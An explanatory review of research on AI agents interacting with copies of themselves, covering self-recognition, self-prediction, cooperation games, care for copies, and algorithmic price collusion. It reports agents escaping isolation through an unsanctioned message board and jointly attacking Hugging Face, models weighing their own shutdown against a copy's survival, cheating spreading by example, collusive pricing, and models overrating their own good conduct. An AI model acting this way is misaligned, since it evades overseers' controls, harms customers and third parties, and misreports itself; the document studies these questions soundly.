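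Models nevertheless differ enough for outsiders to tell them apart. When Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose an African animal from a list, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials and Kimi K2.6 picked the lion in all 20. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked the elephant, and Gemini 3.7 Flash the zebra. Using ten questions of this kind, a program that had recorded each model's habits picked the right model out of 25 in 99% of cases. An agent could test whether its opponent is the same model, without knowing any model's name, by asking it such questions, answering them itself in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers. This would expose most opponents that are different models, but an impostor could get the answers by asking the real model.

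Recognising a copy is also different from regarding it as oneself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was them. The models said yes less than 1% of the time. They said yes 70% of the time after fine-tuning on statements that a model is its weights, 80% after similar training about goals, and 83% after similar training about preferences. Training on statements that a model is one running process brought the figure to 0%. These answers depend on what "I" means, so the original rate of less than 1% isn't a failure of recognition.

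### One model with two voices

A system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, can keep a model from recognising a copy's writing as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles in the voices of 22 characters, then asked the model whether it had written the summaries. In its ordinary voice, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. When playing the pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but when playing the dragon, it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's.

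The model denied writing famous passages that it had memorised, so ease of prediction alone doesn't explain which texts it claimed as its own. It did respond to writing style, which can mislead a player about whether another instance will choose as it does. Two firms might give the same model different styles but the same aims, and its instances would then choose alike but treat each other as strangers. Or the firms might keep the same style and tell only one instance to defect, in which case the other would recognise its own style, cooperate and lose.

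### Predicting one's own behaviour

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words, so two instances with the same prompt may answer differently. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than another model did.

Copies with different inputs have to forecast each other's choices. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note that the first model may have done this by simulating its own processing, without being able to inspect its internal states. The distinction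 matters for theories of introspection, but a copy playing a game with another copy can use either method if its forecast is correct.

Later work has found much less self-knowledge in models without such training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, and the model had to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

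| Information given | The model's forecast about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 when a different model reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |

With the exact questions, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at 0.35, better than the model's own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. The most capable models were not detectably better, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

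A general theory may be good enough against a typical assistant, but it is least useful where models differ most. In the two evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Forecasts from the exact questions scored only 0.11 and 0.22 on these evaluations, but the models saw only the opening of each task. An agent that negotiates for a client is in a similar position to one that follows a company's policies.

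Models also predicted that they would engage in harmful behaviours less often than AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. If this flattering bias extends to defecting, a model will expect too much cooperation from its copies. Fine-tuning on records of a model's behaviour improved some forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before the training.

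In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. This is compatible with the earlier result if a model can say something specific about a decision it has just made but can't describe its general habits. *The Quine Test* (2026) supports this reading. A model's description of itself didn't help another model reproduce the first model's choices on 110 questions, but a list of the first model's answers did. Two agents that want to find out how alike they are should therefore exchange samples of their decisions rather than descriptions of themselves.

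An agent can also run a second instance of itself on its opponent's instructions and watch what it does, but only if it knows those instructions. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models on invented scenarios that matched only a description of the real ones, the results correlated with the models' actual behaviour at just 0.14.

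## Language models playing games against copies of themselves

Two instances of one model can cooperate or defect whether or not they recognise each other, so interpreting an experiment with copies requires knowing what the researchers told the models.

Some researchers pair a model with itself without telling it. This shows what would happen if two firms used the same model and their agents met, but not why the agents would act that way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated only 1.5% of the time in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Two instances that independently cooperate at that rate would make the same move in 97% of rounds, because both nearly always defect.

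Other researchers tell a model that its opponent is a copy of itself and check whether its choices change. The added words cause any change, but the model may have reasoned that its copy will choose as it does, favoured a familiar name, or guessed what the researchers hope to see.

Researchers can also describe a problem such as Newcomb's to a model and ask what one ought to do. The answers show which arguments the model accepts, but not whether it would apply them in a negotiation where nobody points out that the other side is a copy of it.

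### Same-model games in which nobody mentions the copy

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which all six players used the same small model. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the choice. In one version, each player played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and players played only against the other team. In a combined version, players had matches within and between teams and sought both a high personal score and a high team score.

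Two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the combined version, even in first rounds against unknown opponents. The players were copies of each other in all three versions, so that can't explain the difference. The versions differed in both the stated goal and the schedule of matches, and either could have caused it.

Repeated play gives two players a reason to cooperate whether or not they are copies. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionist ones. Two copies that both start generously would therefore keep cooperating, as each would with a generous partner that isn't a copy.

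A mistake about the length of the game can have the same effect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Gemini model that chose tit-for-tat in a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, because it expected four rounds when the true average is 1.33. Against another tit-for-tat player in that game, always cooperating earns 4 points on average and always defecting earns about 5.3, so the cooperation came from an error in arithmetic.

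The last round of a game with a known length is more informative, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round of the cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten.

Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played against themselves and each other. Opus and Gemini 3 Pro were among the nine strongest models, which played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Opus therefore cooperates in the last round out of a general habit that would also benefit its copies. Two instances of Gemini 3 Pro would probably defect against each other in the last round, like the twins in a single-round game.

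These tendencies can change with a new version of a model. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. If two firms use the same model and one upgrades, the other's agent may face a player that has a similar name but behaves very differently.

### Matching is easier than differing

In the two-door game, identical players fail because they make the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a month. Some prompts rewarded two players for giving different answers, as in the two-door game, some rewarded them for giving the same answer, and some offered no reward for either. The players couldn't communicate. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

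| | Two people | Two instances of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In the first row, two instances of a model agree 58% of the time when they have no reason to. This agreement comes from shared habits alone, so most of their success at matching doesn't require reasoning about the other player.

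Incentives still made a difference. Models named the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when there was no reward for matching, and in 78.8% when there was. They evidently looked for an answer that another player would also find obvious. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) likewise found a mixture of reasoning and habit. When both players had the same information, models sometimes coordinated through simple associations without considering what the other player knew, and weaker models did so more often.

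When the game rewarded different answers, the models mostly wrote about choosing something obscure. This is sensible against a stranger, but two copies that look for an obscure city may well find the same one. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time in this condition.

The models could have differed from their copies more often. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also helped copies differ, but made them worse at matching.

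In another variation, the prompt said that the other player was an identical copy. This changed the models' reasoning much more than their choices. They wrote more about randomising when the game rewarded different answers, and more about uniquely obvious answers when it rewarded matching ones. But their agreement fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the first case and rose by only 1.7 in the second.

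Ballestero and colleagues use an example of two firms to illustrate the harm when agents make the same choice. The firms hire from the same pool, half of whose members are highly productive. Each firm's agent can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both read the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69%.

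### "You are playing against yourself"

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the giver loses 0.2 points. But if both give everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. A player that expects its copy to match its contribution gains 0.6 points for every point it gives, so it should give all 10.

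The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. A "collective" prompt told the model to prioritise the common good, a "selfish" prompt told it to maximise its own points, and a "neutral" prompt gave only the rules. In half the games, the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent". In the other half, it gave the model's own name as the opponent's, so GPT-4o was told it would be playing GPT-4o. This was false in the first two studies, where each model played its partner from another company.

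In the first study, the researchers repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round and asked for the model's reasoning. In the second, they reworded the prompts, gave the name only at the start and asked for only a number. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts. The table shows how many more or fewer points each model gave per round when told it was playing itself, for pairs with the same kind of prompt.

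| | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |
| **Second study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

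In the first study, collective models gave less to a supposed copy and selfish models gave more. One sentence in the paper has selfish pairs also giving less, which contradicts its table and conclusions. The largest change was in a mixed pair, where a selfish Qwen3 gave 4.18 points more to a collective Llama 4 when Llama 4 was the supposed copy.

Long and Teplica don't know why the two prompts had opposite effects. They suspect that a model assumes its namesake is as capable as it is, which may make a collective model wary of defection. The same belief might lead a selfish model to see that both would gain by giving. Reasoning about a copy would lead a model to give more under either prompt, so it explains only the selfish models' behaviour.

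A simpler explanation is that a collective model probably gives a lot already, so any disturbance will tend to lower its contribution, while a selfish model has more room to go up. The repeated reminders seem to have been such a disturbance. In one game, Claude's output included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder", which it treated as a sign of competition. Effects were much smaller in the second study, which left out the reminders, and selfish Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave less to a supposed copy instead of more. The reminders can't be the whole explanation, though, because most models' contributions in the first study already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round.

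In the third study, four real copies of one model played together with the same prompt, and the researchers varied only whether they told the models they were playing copies of themselves. They ran 50 games for each combination. When told, collective Claude now contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more, and collective Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Selfish Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

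Collective models responded in the opposite direction from before. Whether the statement was true can't explain this, because a model that sees only pooled contributions can't check it. The groups were also larger, so givers got back less of what they gave, only 0.4 per point with four players.

### Guessing what a similar model will guess

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, guesses 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

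Kim ran 28 models 50 times with each of three prompts, which described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. The words "like you" lowered the models' median guesses by only 1.15 points on average, and 13 of the 21 medians didn't change.

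Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence that the models treat AIs differently from humans is strong, but a model can meet Kim's criterion for self-awareness without treating models like itself any differently from other AIs. Many models already guessed 0 against other AIs, so they couldn't guess lower against models like themselves.

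The game is also a poor test of reasoning about copies. If all players are exact copies and name the same number, they tie whatever the number is, so this gives them no reason to guess lower. A model that guesses lower against similar AIs is probably predicting that they are good at game theory, and it could predict the same of any capable opponent, copy or not.

### One round with a twin

The experiment by Kundu and colleagues avoids several of these problems because it lasts only one round and defines similarity as how alike two players' reasoning and conclusions are. In an earlier version of the prompt, they told the models only that the players were similar. Some models took this to mean that the players' answers were correlated, and others that the players shared a style or values.

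The models' written reasoning fits the theory fairly well. As the similarity score rose, the models described the other player first as independent, then as correlated with them, and finally as predictable. Arguments like Hofstadter's appeared in up to 96% of answers at high scores. The models rarely expressed concern for the players' joint welfare, so they seem to have cooperated because they thought it would earn them more.

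The models disagreed about what a 70% similarity score implies about the other player's move in the remaining 30% of cases. Most assumed the other player would defect, as it would against a stranger. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate. A few assumed the other player would make the opposite move. Defecting is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the model should defect. The break-even score is 50% under the first assumption and 75% under the second, so two models can reason correctly from the same score and choose differently.

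Other results suggest that merely mentioning similarity can be enough to make models cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable.

The answers may also come from training data, which includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Language models may repeat the argument that twins should cooperate without working anything out. Some prompts even contain an answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that names the game and states that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges as a confound. Changing the payoffs is a useful check, because a memorised conclusion wouldn't change with them. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues retested cooperated at lower scores when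 cooperation became more valuable. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number made no real difference, as the theory predicts.

### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

According to Kundu and colleagues, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) showed that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. More capable models may therefore be more willing to treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose.

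Expressing an attitude towards a described problem is different from choosing a move in a game, though. Kundu and colleagues used 150 of these Newcomb-like questions to measure how similar models were, then told the models their similarity scores before they played a prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff was 1.43, compared with 2 for full cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to a higher average, even though the Newcomb-like questions are closer to the decision the players faced. The models' choices depended mainly on how high the score was and very little on which questions it came from.

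### Caring about a copy or predicting it

An agent may also give points to a copy because it cares about the copy, regardless of what it expects the copy to do. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate this motive from self-interest in three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model ran a simulated account and paid 10 credits a round for its own upkeep. If its balance fell below zero, the simulated platform would shut it down. The model chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance, which could not influence the choice.

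The prompts described the other instance in several ways, including as the model's "continuation" or a "fork". Both had the same history up to that point, and the two descriptions differed only in that word. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for either as highly as its own. It usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Since the word did not change what either instance could do, Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model cared more about an instance that seemed closer to itself.

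Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, including instances of other models. It valued their credits as highly as its own and would accept its own shutdown to keep them running. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let the platform shut down an instance that reportedly spent its spare credits on video games. If researchers had paired Fable only with its copies, they would have seen full cooperation and might have wrongly attributed it to the similarity between them.

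In another condition, the prompt said that the evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits for the model. Copies would then all do better if they helped each other whenever they lost little by it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 instead became more selfish, even towards copies. Fable began to value its copies' credits more than other models'. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as reasoning about players whose behaviour Fable can predict. But if Fable took the average to cover all its instances, a copy's credits would count directly towards its own success, and it wouldn't need to predict anything.

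The models' explanations don't settle such questions. When told that future partners would see its decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous, but the summaries of its reasoning often didn't mention reputation. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models behave very differently depending on how the task is framed, so the results may not apply to other situations.

Agents that favor their own kind can hurt a group that needs to cooperate. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played cooperative games. When the agents could see each other's family names, they clustered with others that had the same label, although nothing in the task rewarded this. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more tokens to reach a decision.

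Models can also cooperate better because they process information similarly, even if they place no value on each other's outcomes and have no information about how similar they are. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) examined all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model paired with itself, and found that models with more similar internal representations cooperated more. One game involved guessing a secret word from a one-word hint, where shared associations help directly.

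### Cheating by example

Perrault and Wilder raise the same question about a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some apparently gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They may have cared about the group, shared its goals, or found it easy to coordinate because they were alike. Perrault and Wilder point out that similar agents can guess where the others will look for a message board.

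Agents that can read each other's messages can also influence each other in ways that don't depend on being copies. For example, an agent that sees a teammate cheat and go unpunished may cheat too.

Copies can make the same choice without seeing each other, whereas an agent that follows an example changes its behaviour because of what it saw. When cheating spreads by example, the effect is causal, so even causal decision theory takes it into account. Similarity between copies may still speed the spread, because an example that leads one instance to cheat will probably lead the next to do the same.

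The two mechanisms require different precautions. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work would stop cheating from spreading by example, but it wouldn't stop copies that each decide on their own to cheat because they expect all the others to.

### When customers pay for the cooperation

Most of these experiments treat cooperation as a success because they count only the players' points. But if the players are sellers in a market, their cooperation makes customers pay higher prices. Kundu and colleagues' game with two sellers shows how this could happen between copies. If both charge 5, each earns 5. A seller that charges 4 while the other charges 5 earns 6, so ordinary sellers keep undercutting each other until both charge 2.

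A seller with a similar rival has to consider that the rival may cut its price too. If the rival follows with probability b, cutting the price from 5 to 4 earns 4b + 6(1 − b), or 6 − 2b. When b is above one half, this is less than the 5 the seller earns if both keep their prices. Kundu and colleagues show that when b is above two thirds, charging 5 is the only stable outcome. The sellers then earn two and a half times as much as they would at a price of 2, at their customers' expense, without exchanging messages or threatening retaliation.

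Pricing programs can also collude without being similar. Affonso cites research by Calvano and colleagues in which simple reinforcement learners arrived at collusive prices without being programmed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how much more.

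Those agents set prices repeatedly and could see what their rivals had charged, so the threat of a price war could keep prices high even between agents running on different models. A single-round pricing game would remove that threat. If agents charged more in such a game after learning that their rival ran on the same model, the similarity itself would be raising prices for customers.
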